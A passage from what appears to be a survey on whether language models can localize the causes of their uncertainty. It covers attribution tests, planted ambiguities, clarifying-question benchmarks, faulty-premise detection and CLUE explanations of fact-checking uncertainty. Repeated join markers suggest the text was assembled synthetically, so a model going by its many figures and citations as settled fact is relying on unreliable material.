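The other condition, validity, requires the altered inputs to be of a kind that the model was trained to handle. Otherwise, the experiment may measure how the model responds to unusual text. Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, that learned by filling in masked tokens, so masking a word gives it a familiar type of input. Most language models learn by predicting the next token and have no comparable training on missing words. A clarified question is ordinary text, so it meets this condition more easily than a question with a word removed.

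### What happens when words are removed

A common test is to remove the highest-scoring parts of an input and check whether the uncertainty falls. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, warn that this can add uncertainty, because the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "the bank" from the question about the man in the suit leaves a sentence that breaks off after "into", followed by a "there" that refers to nothing. The model's entropy might rise from 0.811 bits towards 1 bit. The test would then count against a method that had correctly given "the bank" a high score.

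Replacing words avoids the gap but can give a different result. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attributions of language models' predictions by keeping the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleting the others or replacing them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. They compared the result with those for 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that the attribution beats, so 50% is chance.

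In one example, the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" gets a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty review. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, so the two words retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the effect. Replacing the other words instead of deleting them produces "gorgeous a seductive an" and a probability of 0.61, which means the same two words retain 39%. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

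Basu and Chakraborty found larger differences in tests of seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence implies another, attention-based attributions had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The difference was reversed on long film reviews, where the same model's win rate was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the choice between deletion and replacement moved five attributions across the 55% threshold they use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and treating a disagreement as uncertainty about the attribution's quality.

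Comparing with random selections matters because removing almost any words tends to change a prediction. In 18 of 56 English tests with deletion, the attribution did worse than chance. The win rates also had almost no correlation with how well the attributions matched words that people had marked as reasons for the answer.

The number of words removed can also distort the results. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. The test was meant to be gentler than deleting all the low-scoring words, but it keeps more of the text when a method gives every word a high score. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 20 with scores from DeepLIFT, an established method. The random scores got the better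 result, 0.132 compared with 0.087.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen to give a fixed average. For example, raising scores of 0.64 and 0.36 to the power 0.5 gives 0.8 and 0.6, which increases their average from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing their order. With this correction, random scores came last on both models when the test was whether the kept words were enough to preserve the output. Random scores still beat at least two real attribution methods on each model when the test was whether removing high-scoring words changed the output.

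Both studies evaluated explanations of predictions, not of uncertainty. The method of removing words may matter even more for uncertainty, because damaged text can itself make a model less certain.

### Does added uncertainty reach the scores?

Schiller and colleagues evaluated uncertainty attributions, though for tables and images. They adapted four properties from research on explaining predictions and added a fifth, conveyance, which is how reliably uncertainty carries over to the scores of the features responsible for it. For example, if an experimenter adds uncertainty to one feature, that feature's score should rise.

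| Property | What they measured | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Change in uncertainty as the highest-scoring features are replaced | 1 |
| Consistency | Similarity of the scores when the method runs again on the same input | 2 |
| Continuity | Stability of the scores under small changes to the input | 1 |
| Compactness | Concentration of the attribution on a few features | 1 |
| Conveyance | Rise in rank of a disturbed feature, and match with a calculation of how uncertainty should spread to the scores | 3 |

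In one study, researchers used two small neural networks, one that predicted the quality of wines from 11 measurements and one that recognized handwritten digits. They ran each network repeatedly with random parts switched off and used a standard attribution method to explain every prediction. They then used the variance of a feature's score across the runs as its uncertainty attribution.

The conveyance test for wine changed one measurement to an extreme value, four standard deviations above its average. If that measurement's rank changes from r to r′, the score is (r − r′)/r. A rise from fourth to first place scores 0.75, and a fall from second to sixth scores −2. Gradient-based methods scored about 0.7, while SHAP and LIME, which alter the input many times, scored about −0.5 and −2.0. The gradient-based methods' rankings were also far more consistent when the experiment was repeated, with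 a correlation of at least 0.96, compared with less than 0.13 for SHAP and LIME.

The evidence for this advantage comes only from the wine data, because SHAP and LIME in their pure form required too much computation to run on the images. The advantage also partly reflects how the attributions were calculated. Taking the variance across runs assumes that the explanation method adds no randomness, but SHAP and LIME rely on random sampling. Schiller and colleagues included them to check that the metrics would detect this problem. The result therefore doesn't show that gradients would locate ambiguous phrases better than ShaQ, which compares entropies directly.

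The metrics also gave conflicting results. On the digit images, every method scored negative on the rise in rank, meaning that disturbed patches usually became less prominent. This metric was almost uncorrelated with the other measures of conveyance. Schiller and colleagues suggest that the disturbance may have been poorly chosen for images. An extreme value also need not make a model uncertain. If the model does not use the feature, the feature's score should stay low, and a test that rewards a rise would penalize a correct attribution. A better test would first check that the model had reacted.

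### Planting a cause

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, included such a check in a test for explanations of text classifiers. They added invented tokens to some training texts and made them determine the correct label. Classifiers trained on this data labelled new texts containing the tokens almost perfectly, while classifiers trained only on the original texts were right half the time. This showed that the first group relied on the tokens, so a faithful attribution should rank them highest.

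A similar test for uncertainty needs no retraining, because an experimenter can plant an ambiguity in the question:

1. The experimenter chooses a clear question that the model answers consistently, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film *The Jungle Book*?"
2. Deleting "1967" plants an ambiguity in the reference to the film, since the snake in the 2016 film had a different voice.
3. In a separate copy, a control edit rewords another phrase without changing the meaning, for example by replacing "voiced the snake" with "was the voice of the snake".
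4. The model answers all three versions many times with the same decoding settings. The experimenter groups the answers once and computes the entropy for each version.
5. The localization method receives a version with both edits and scores its phrases. It succeeds if the reference to the film ranks first.

The control is necessary because harmless rewording can also affect a model. Basu and Chakraborty had GPT-2 classify film reviews using five different prompts, and its average confidence ranged from 56% to 69%. The control edit also shows whether a localization method merely picks out any edited phrase.

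Suppose, with invented figures, that the model answers "Sterling Holloway" to the original question in 95% of samples and "Scarlett Johansson" in 5%, an entropy of 0.286 bits. With the control edit, the split is 94% to 6%, or 0.327 bits. With the planted ambiguity, it is 60% to 40%, or 0.971 bits. The effect of the plant beyond that of harmless rewording is

(H_plant − H_original) − (H_control − H_original) = H_plant − H_control = 0.644 bits.

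The experimenter can compare this figure with the size of the method's score and also check the ranking. Reliable figures require many samples. The standard error of the original question's entropy is about 0.3 bits with ten answers and about 0.1 bits with 100.

If the planted ambiguous phrase has almost no effect, the model may know only one of the films. Such questions are worth keeping as a separate group, because a faithful method should give the phrase a low score on them. A method that only recognizes what people find ambiguous would give it a high score whether or not the model reacts to it. Dong and colleagues' 2018 noise test can't make this distinction, because noise may change the output at any important word.

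The location of the plant should vary from question to question. If every plant were in a name or title, a rule that always chose one would do much better than a random choice, which is right 20% of the time when a question has five candidate phrases. The original question also needs to have low entropy. Otherwise, it might already contain a stronger cause of uncertainty than the plant, which a correct method would rank first.

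Success on planted ambiguities would show that a method can find a cause whose location is known, but natural ambiguities may be harder. Removing a year leaves an obvious gap, and the prompt for ShaQ's localizer on AmbigQA already lists missing years as something to look for. Many real questions are ambiguous in subtler ways, such as whether a film's release date means its premiere or its general release. Human-written clarifications could supply more realistic cases, with the clarified question as the starting point and the original as the version with the planted ambiguity. Someone would have to remove the faulty clarifications that Tang and colleagues found.

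Success with one planted phrase is also weak evidence that a method can find causes that work together. Bastings and colleagues found that multiplying the gradient by the input always identified a single planted token in one type of classifier. When the label depended on two tokens, the average share of those tokens ranked at the top fell to between 0.35 and 0.92. Results also varied by model. The length of the gradient found at least 99% of the planted tokens in seven of nine tests on BERT, then a widely used language model, but only about half of them in most tests on an older type of network. A localization method would therefore need testing with several planted phrases that interact, and on each model it is meant to explain.

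## Do models ask about the part that is missing or wrong?

A model can also point to part of an input by asking about it. In the problem about Janet's eggs, a model that asks "How many eggs did she have at first?" identifies the missing fact, while one that asks "Could you give me more details?" does not. ConfuseBench used such questions to diagnose the kind of uncertainty, but they can also show whether a model has found the right part of the input. This behavioural test requires no access to the model's internals, and it also works for facts that are absent from the text.

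### Finding one missing value

Clarifying questions are hard to grade in ordinary conversation because several may be reasonable. Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and MIT, designed the problems in QuestBench so that each question is either right or wrong. They describe each problem as a set of variables, the values each variable can take, constraints that connect the variables, the values already known, and a target variable. In the Janet example, x₀ is the number of eggs she had, x₁ is the number she ate, and the target y is the number she has now. The constraint is y = x₀ − x₁, and the only known value is x₁ = 1. The problem is underspecified because the constraint and the value of x₁ do not determine y.

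QuestBench uses only problems in which one more value determines the target. In this example, that value is x₀, and the model chooses from a list of options: ask for x₀, ask for x₁, or ask nothing. Accuracy on these problems also sets an upper limit on accuracy when more values are missing, since a problem missing k values becomes a one-value problem after k − 1 good questions.

Li and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of variables, the number of constraints, the depth of a search backwards from the target, and the average number of random guesses needed to find a correct option. If s of the n options are correct, that average is (n + 1)/(s + 1). Janet's problem has three variables, one constraint, a search depth of 1, and an average of (3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2 guesses.

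The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the goal is to find out whether she has some other property. In the planning problems, the model has a partial description of stacked blocks and must find the shortest series of moves to a goal. The school mathematics problems are given both as word problems and as equations, and human annotators removed one necessary value from each. The mathematics problems have 3.5 variables on average, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning.

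| Percentage of correct choices | Logic | Planning | Mathematics (equations) | Mathematics (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
| Search program, depth 10 | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

These four models scored above 80% on school mathematics, but none reached 50% on logic or planning. The last row is for an ordinary program that searches up to ten steps deep. On logic problems, the models' accuracy fell as each of the four measures of difficulty rose. On planning problems, accuracy was almost unrelated to search depth or the number of variables, but o1-preview's accuracy had a correlation of −0.54 with the expected number of guesses. Li and colleagues suggest that some models were guessing or checking options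 one at a time.

A model might choose the wrong question because the problem is too hard for it, so Li and colleagues restored the missing value and kept only the problems that the model could then solve. On planning, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's accuracy at choosing the question rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, so it still chose wrongly in almost half of the problems whose complete version it could solve. On logic, the filter removed none of Gemini's 1,150 problems, so its accuracy did not change. This result is less informative because the complete logic problems have true-or-false answers, many have several complete versions, and solving one version was enough to pass the filter.

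Recognizing that something is missing is also a different skill from identifying it. In a separate test, models could answer "not sure" when a problem was underspecified. Across models and problems, success on this test correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.29) with choosing the right question. When GPT-4o had to answer planning problems directly, it answered "not sure" in 0.7% of cases, although 41.8% of the problems were underspecified.

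### Asking without a prompt to do so

QuestBench supplies the possible questions, but users who leave out a fact usually don't hint that anything is missing. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models ask for missing information on their own. Their dataset, CRITIC-math, has 1,311 incomplete test problems, which they made by removing either the goal or one premise from existing mathematics problems. For example, one original problem says a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute and asks for its speed in inches per second. An incomplete version omits either the speed in feet per minute or the question.

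Five models received each problem alone, and then again with an instruction to ask for information if they needed it.

| Percentage of responses that asked a question | Problem alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 19 to 34 | 44 to 56 |
| Missing goal | 3 to 35 | 35 to 58 |
| Complete problem | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 |

The ranges cover DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 Plus, o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Claude 3.7 on problems from two sources. The instruction roughly doubled the average rate and caused few needless questions. When models did not ask, they often reasoned for longer. On problems from the easier source, o3-mini used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens when a premise was missing as when the problem was complete.

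However, these figures are weak evidence of localization, because a question about something irrelevant, such as the bicycle's colour, would have counted as a success. When the prompt included the instruction, Huang and colleagues counted any response that contained the word "clarification". Without the instruction, they had another model judge only whether the response asked a question.

Training may partly explain why models often don't ask for missing information. Developers often use reinforcement learning to reward models for correct final answers to complete problems, which doesn't reward checking whether a problem is complete. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a score that is highest when a model asks for the missing premise and lowest when it silently invents one. Training on answers alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score on incomplete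 problems from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3. Llama 3.1 8B's score, which was already low, rose from 3.3 to 6.2.

They then took complete problems, removed or altered one critical condition in each, and recorded the change. Training that included these problems raised Qwen3-8B's score to 51.7. A simpler scheme that rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" reached 48.7, so most of the gain came from learning not to answer. They also scored the model with the same rubric they used in training, which favours their method.

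### Missing premises and wrong ones

A wrong premise can be harder to notice than a missing one because it lets the model finish the calculation. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem gives no price for Jones's items. If the question begins "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replies that it cannot determine the total in dollars. If it begins "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplies 14 items by $3 and answers 42. That answer is defensible because "given that" can introduce a hypothetical price. But in similar tests with text passages, models sometimes wrote "The passage states" before a premise that was not in the passage.

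Two benchmarks from a group at Jilin University compare how often models detect faulty premises on their own and when asked. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li et al., 2025) presents 1,200 flawed mathematics problems. In one, a library has 50 books, half in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but another sentence says that 20% are in German. Other problems contain a false inference from the premises or a mistake in a partial solution. A response passes only if it identifies the specific flaw, so the benchmark tests localization as well as detection.

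Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, did the same for programming. They produced 1,800 faulty tasks by adding misleading comments or hints, deleting a randomly chosen element such as a variable name, or deleting the premise ranked second by a measure of importance. Both studies tested 15 models. The table gives the percentage of flaws detected by each of four models tested in both studies.

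| Model | Mathematics, spontaneous | Mathematics, on request | Code, spontaneous | Code, on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 | 43 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 73.2 | 23 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 | 26 | 68 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 | 12 | 71 |

The gap is largest for o4-mini, which pointed out flaws unprompted least often of all the models in both studies but did well when asked to find them. It could evidently find many of the flaws, so its failure to mention them unprompted is weak evidence about that ability.

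A model that objects to everything can also appear good at detecting flaws on request. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a test of 120 questions with a false premise and 120 without one. When instructed to challenge premises, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of the false premises but also to 57% of the sound questions. Only 53% of its explicit objections to false premises matched a reference correction. The table's rates for flawed problems therefore need to be compared with the rates of false alarms on sound ones. CRITIC-math found few false alarms, but it tested much larger models on a different task.

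Reasoning at length does not solve the problem. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that reasoning models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged when the question strongly presupposed them. In a manual analysis of 240 responses that supported false claims, 57% expressed uncertainty in their reasoning. *RPCBench* (2026), which tested seven models on requests for recommendations, found that when models detected a flaw in the request while reasoning, they left it out of the final answer 27% of the time.

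### Models from 2026

The QuestBench scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and no scores for 2026 models appear to have been published. The closest substitute is DiscoBench, a benchmark for web search agents introduced in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Its 211 questions, mainly in Chinese, take several steps to answer and contain 463 ambiguities or factual errors in total. For example, a description may fit several people, or a ranking may lack a stated criterion. At each step the agent can search, answer, or ask a simulated user, who then supplies a clue. The agent is credited with detecting an ambiguity only if it asks about that specific ambiguity.

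Tao and colleagues ran the test with a neutral prompt and with one that warned of possible ambiguity. The detection scores are F1 scores from 0 to 100.

| Model | Detection, neutral | Detection, warned | Correct questions, neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5 | 75.6 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9 | 68.9 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.6 | 63.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 16.0 | 51.8 | 94.7 |

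Without a warning, models from the first half of 2026 still missed many ambiguities, but when they asked a question, it was usually about the right thing. The questions were this accurate partly because of which ambiguities prompted them. Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, or about 15 in total, and these may have concerned the most obvious cases. Factual errors were often easier to detect than descriptions that fitted several people, probably because an error conflicts with the search results, while an agent given an ambiguous description can continue with one plausible candidate.

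Many agents kept searching when they should have asked the user. On the ambiguous steps that all the compared models reached, agents got 93.4% right when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed directly, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. Tao and colleagues interpret the repeated searches as a sign that the agent had noticed several candidates but did not ask the user about them. Harder steps may also lead to more searching, which would lower the last figure even if the agent had not noticed several candidates.

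*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested newer models on 50 medical conversations with half of the final message withheld. Claude Opus 4.8 gave an inappropriately confident answer in 6% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 14%, Grok 4.3 in 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%. These rates are imprecise because the sample was small (the range for Opus 4.8 is 2% to 16%). They also changed with the choice of judge, and the judge used for these figures was GPT-5.5, one of the models tested. The results suggest that some recent models handle obvious gaps fairly well, although flagging a gap is easier than saying which fact is missing.

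### Choosing the question that removes the most entropy

The counterfactual definition of cause suggests that a model should ask the question whose answer would reduce its uncertainty the most. The reduction in entropy, averaged over the user's possible replies, is often called the information gain. Hou and colleagues compute the same quantity, mutual information, but with written clarifications in place of the user's replies.

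*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses a simplified version to create training data. Five language models answer a user's request, and a program computes the semantic entropy of their answers. Another model judges separately whether the request lacks essential information. If the two signals disagree, a further model decides. When the request needs clarification, a model writes three possible questions about different aspects of it and simulates the user's reply to each. The five models then answer again with each reply, and the method keeps the question whose reply reduces the entropy most.

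In an invented example, three of the five models answer 2001 to "In which year did President Bush take office?" and two answer 1989, so the entropy is 0.971 bits. One candidate question is "Which President Bush?" The simulated user replies "George W. Bush", all five models then answer 2001, and the gain is 0.971 bits. Another candidate is "Does 'take office' mean the election or the inauguration?" The user replies "the inauguration", the answers stay split three to two, and the gain is zero. The method therefore keeps the question about the name.

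The entropy estimates are coarse because five answers can form groups in only seven patterns of sizes, which give seven possible values. Yang and colleagues treat a request as uncertain when the entropy exceeds 0.45. A single dissenting answer gives 0.722 bits or 0.500 nats, so any disagreement among the five models exceeds the threshold in either unit. The method also uses one simulated reply per question instead of averaging over possible replies, so the result depends on which reply the simulator happens to give.

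Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 of the resulting examples to train a model with 8 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of information gain, they also trained a version on examples whose questions they had selected without using it. Another model judged how often each version asked about the right aspect of the request.

| Test set | Without information gain | With information gain |
|---|---|---|
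| ClariLM-test | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| IN3 | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| CLAMBER | 45.0% | 62.3% |

The two versions were about equally accurate at deciding whether to ask (77.7% and 79.6% on the first test set), so information gain mainly improved the choice of what to ask about, which is the part that involves localization. A further round of reinforcement learning raised the last figure to 63.7% on CLAMBER but lowered it to 63.2% on IN3.

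### Questions that inform without helping

A user's answer to a clarifying question can reveal a lot about them without improving the result. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline but different arrival times. Asking for the latest acceptable arrival time would help the agent choose, while asking which airline the user prefers would only reveal something about the user.

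They therefore score a question by how much it improves the outcome of the task. For a conversation so far h and a piece of information z that the agent could request, the value is

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h),

where Q is the average success if the agent asks for z and then continues, and V is the average success if it continues without that question. The agent can still ask its own questions in the second case, so g measures only what the extra question adds. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time after asking about arrival times and 50% otherwise, the question is worth 0.3.

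During training, Huang and colleagues start several continuations from the same point in the conversation with the same hidden user goal, some with the question and some without. They use the difference in success to train a small controller to predict the value of each question, and they use the same outcomes to train the agent. The two have to be trained together because a better agent may make more use of a reply or need it less. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is positive. Otherwise, the agent continues.

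With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. On IN3 it correctly judged whether an instruction was underspecified in 84.0% of cases, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative. Several other leads were small. On requests with false premises, it scored 61.3%, compared with 60.2% for the best alternative, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

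Huang and colleagues also replaced the predicted value with a measure of information gain when choosing which questions to try during training. The results were worse in all six settings compared. In two customer service settings, they were even worse than with no guidance, by 3.3 points for an airline and 2.0 points for a telecoms company. This may be because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

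This is consistent with the CLAIM results, because the two studies measure different things. Huang and colleagues define information gain as what a reply reveals about the user's goal, while CLAIM measures the change in the models' answers. In the flight example, learning the preferred airline would leave the choice of flight as uncertain as before, so CLAIM would also score that question low. The two measures differ more when several answers are equally good. If a user wants the name of one main faction in the English Civil War, asking which faction could remove one bit of entropy without improving the answer.

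An agent can also get better task results without finding every gap. On requests with missing information, CLEAT answered 48.4% correctly but resolved all the required points in only 34.9%. For some of the correct answers, the agent must therefore have guessed the unresolved points, or those points must not have mattered. A separate component also lists what the agent can ask about, so the controller ranks possible gaps but doesn't discover them. Training and testing both used simulated users.

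### A question that any reader could ask

A model that asks the correct question has found what a problem is missing, but it need not have used its own uncertainty to find it. Janet's initial number of eggs is missing from the problem itself. The search program that solves almost all of the QuestBench problems finds this missing value by following the constraints, without assigning probabilities to the number of eggs. A language model could do something similar by treating "What does this problem lack?" as a reasoning task.

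Models trained to ask questions could also choose them without detecting uncertainty. CLAIM measures disagreement among five other models, but the trained model then chooses its question in a single run without measuring entropy. It may have learned that requests for coffee shops usually need a location. CLEAT depends more on the particular agent, because a question has value only if that agent does better after hearing the reply. But the controller learns which questions help from past successes and failures, so it doesn't need to detect how uncertain the agent is at the time.

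Separating the two explanations requires inputs where what the problem leaves out differs from what the model is uncertain about. For example, a model that always answers "Scarlett Johansson" to the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book* has no measured uncertainty about it. If it still asks which film the user means, its question is useful, but uncertainty between the two actors cannot have prompted it.

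To test whether a model asks for clarification because of its own uncertainty, an experiment could use ambiguous questions that the model can answer reliably for either film once the user specifies which one. Without that detail, the model would split its answers evenly on some questions and give the same answer 95% of the time on others. If its uncertainty leads it to ask, it should ask more often about the first group, even when human readers find both groups equally ambiguous. If it asks equally often about both, it is probably responding to the wording of the question. Comparing models with different knowledge would not be enough, because a model that has never learned about the 1967 film cannot ask about it, whether or not it monitors its own uncertainty.

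## When asked to explain their uncertainty, do models name the parts that cause it?

A clarifying question shows only indirectly what makes a model unsure. A more direct method is to ask the model why it is unsure and check which words of the input its explanation mentions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence in the model's output.

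### Explaining uncertainty about conflicting evidence

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) tests models' explanations of their uncertainty in fact-checking, where uncertainty often comes from conflicting evidence. Its method, CLUE, gives a model a claim and two pieces of evidence, and the model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities of these three verdicts, which ranges from zero to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. It gets the probabilities from the model's scores for the three labels, so it doesn't need repeated sampling.

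Suppose the claim is "Vitamin D prevents colds". In one passage, people who took vitamin D had fewer colds, and in the other, a trial found no difference. A good explanation of the model's uncertainty would mention the conflict between "fewer colds" and "no difference".

CLUE searches for such pairs of spans in the model's attention weights. It uses the final-layer attention head (a single set of these weights) that matters most for the verdict. It compares the claim with each passage and the passages with each other. For every pair of tokens from the two texts being compared, it averages the attention weights in both directions. A standard network-clustering algorithm then groups strongly linked tokens, and neighbouring tokens in a group form a span. CLUE scores each pair of spans based on its attention weights, and GPT-4o then labels the pairs as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

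The simpler version of CLUE puts the three highest-scoring pairs and their labels in the prompt. It instructs the model to give a verdict and explain how each pair affects its confidence. The steered version uses the same prompt but also changes the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weight on every token outside the chosen spans by 0.01, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. If the chosen tokens originally had 20% of the attention, they end up with

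0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 96%.

Sun and colleagues chose these heads by switching off each head in turn on 300 examples and measuring how much the entropy changed.

Both versions of CLUE were compared with a plain prompt that asks the model to find the three most influential pairs itself. This prompt is the most direct test of whether a model can name what makes it unsure, because CLUE selects the words for the model in advance.

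### Scoring an explanation with inserted words

Sun and colleagues checked the explanations with Entropy-CCT, a test they adapted from an existing test of faithfulness. The test inserts a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and measures the absolute change in entropy. It also records whether the model's explanation mentions the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention the inserted word more often when it changes the entropy a lot than when it barely does.

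The score is the correlation between the change in entropy and whether the explanation mentions the word:

r = [(M₁ − M₀) / s] × √(p(1 − p)),

where M₁ is the average change for words that the explanations mention, M₀ is the average for the other words, s is the standard deviation of all the changes, and p is the proportion of words mentioned.

For example, suppose four insertions change the entropy by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 bits, and the explanations mention only the words that caused the two largest changes. Then M₁ is 0.25, M₀ is 0.05, s is about 0.112 and p is 0.5, so r is about 0.89. If the explanations mentioned only the other two words, r would be −0.89. If they mentioned only the words with changes of 0.3 and 0, r would be 0.

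The original test used the shift in the verdict probabilities, while Entropy-CCT uses the change in entropy. Suppose a word moves the three probabilities from 70%, 20% and 10% to 10%, 20% and 70%. The original test scores the word as highly influential because it reverses the verdict. Entropy-CCT records no change because the model is exactly as unsure as before.

Sun and colleagues used 600 claims from HealthVer, which pairs health claims with extracts from scientific abstracts, and 600 from DRUID, whose evidence often consists of longer web articles. They made 12 altered versions of each input, so each correlation is based on 7,200 insertions.

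| Model | Dataset | Plain prompt | Spans in prompt | Spans and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 13B | HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma 2 9B | HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B | DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With the plain prompt, all six correlations were negative. The models were slightly more likely to mention words that barely affected their uncertainty than words that affected it a lot. Supplying the spans brought the correlations to zero or above, and steering raised them further. Four of the six steered correlations were significant at the 1% level.

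The plain prompt did better in two smaller tests on HealthVer than in the larger tests, but it still scored below steering. With three pieces of evidence, Qwen2.5 scored 0.08 with the plain prompt and 0.13 with steering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.12 and 0.18 respectively. Reasoning first may therefore help models name the right words, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model on one dataset.

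### How much these correlations show

Even the highest correlation in the table, 0.102, is small. It means that changes in entropy account for only about 1% of the variation in which words the explanations mention. Sun and colleagues interpret each 0.01 of correlation as about one percentage point in the chance that an explanation mentions an influential word. That conversion works if explanations mention about half of the inserted words and half of the inserted words count as influential. If explanations mention only 10% of them, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about 6 points rather than 10.

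The significance test also treats all 7,200 insertions as independent, although each input supplies 12 of them. The steered result for Qwen2.5 on HealthVer, 0.033, could easily lose significance in a test that accounted for this grouping. The steered results on DRUID are much less likely to.

Combining insertions from different inputs could also produce a positive correlation even if, within each passage, explanations were no more likely to mention the influential words. In a short passage, an added word may both change the entropy more and be more likely to appear in the explanation. Comparing only the 12 versions of the same input would avoid this problem.

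CLUE also selects spans for their importance to the verdict, not to the entropy, so it may pick a phrase that causes no uncertainty, like "take office" in the Bush question. Entropy-CCT doesn't fully correct for this because it gives an explanation as much credit for mentioning a word that made the model more certain as for mentioning one that made it less certain.

More importantly, a random adverb is a poor substitute for a real cause of uncertainty. An explanation could omit the adverb and still correctly identify the conflict between the two passages. A more direct test would change "no difference" to "fewer colds", measure how far the entropy falls, and check whether the explanation of the original input mentioned "no difference".

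The models didn't follow the supplied spans closely either. Even with steering, the explanations mentioned only 15% to 44% of the supplied pairs, depending on the model and dataset, and 20% to 77% of the pairs they mentioned were not on the list. Some spans were hard to use because they were incomplete or vague, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". Sun and colleagues found such spans in 35 of the 150 pairs they checked by hand. GPT-4o had labelled 86% of the 150 pairs correctly, and most of its errors appeared in the explanations.

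Human raters preferred CLUE's explanations to those from the plain prompt. In an automatic check, the steered explanations also implied the model's verdict more often, 68% to 85% of the time compared with 53% to 74% for the plain prompt. But this check measures coherence, and an accurate explanation of a model's uncertainty might imply neither verdict if the model is evenly divided between two.

### Does stated uncertainty match the spread of answers?

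A model's explanation of its uncertainty is of little use if the model does not express the uncertainty it has. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines faithful uncertainty as a match between the confidence a model expresses in words and how consistently it gives the same answer. This differs from accuracy, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is faithful if it sounds certain.

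Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, measure this match with a score from earlier work. For a response that makes one claim, it is

F = 1 − |D − C|,

where C is the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the claim and D is how certain the wording sounds, both from 0 to 1. If 60% of the samples contradict a claim, C is 0.4. Stating the claim flatly (D = 1) scores 0.4, while calling it "possible" (D ≈ 0.5) scores about 0.9. The overall score sorts responses into ten bands of C and averages the bands equally. A model that always sounds certain therefore scores about 0.5.

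Most models score close to that. *MetaFaith* (2025) found scores of about 0.5 or lower without special instructions, because models often sounded certain even when their answers varied widely. Asking them to express uncertainty raised scores by at most 0.2.

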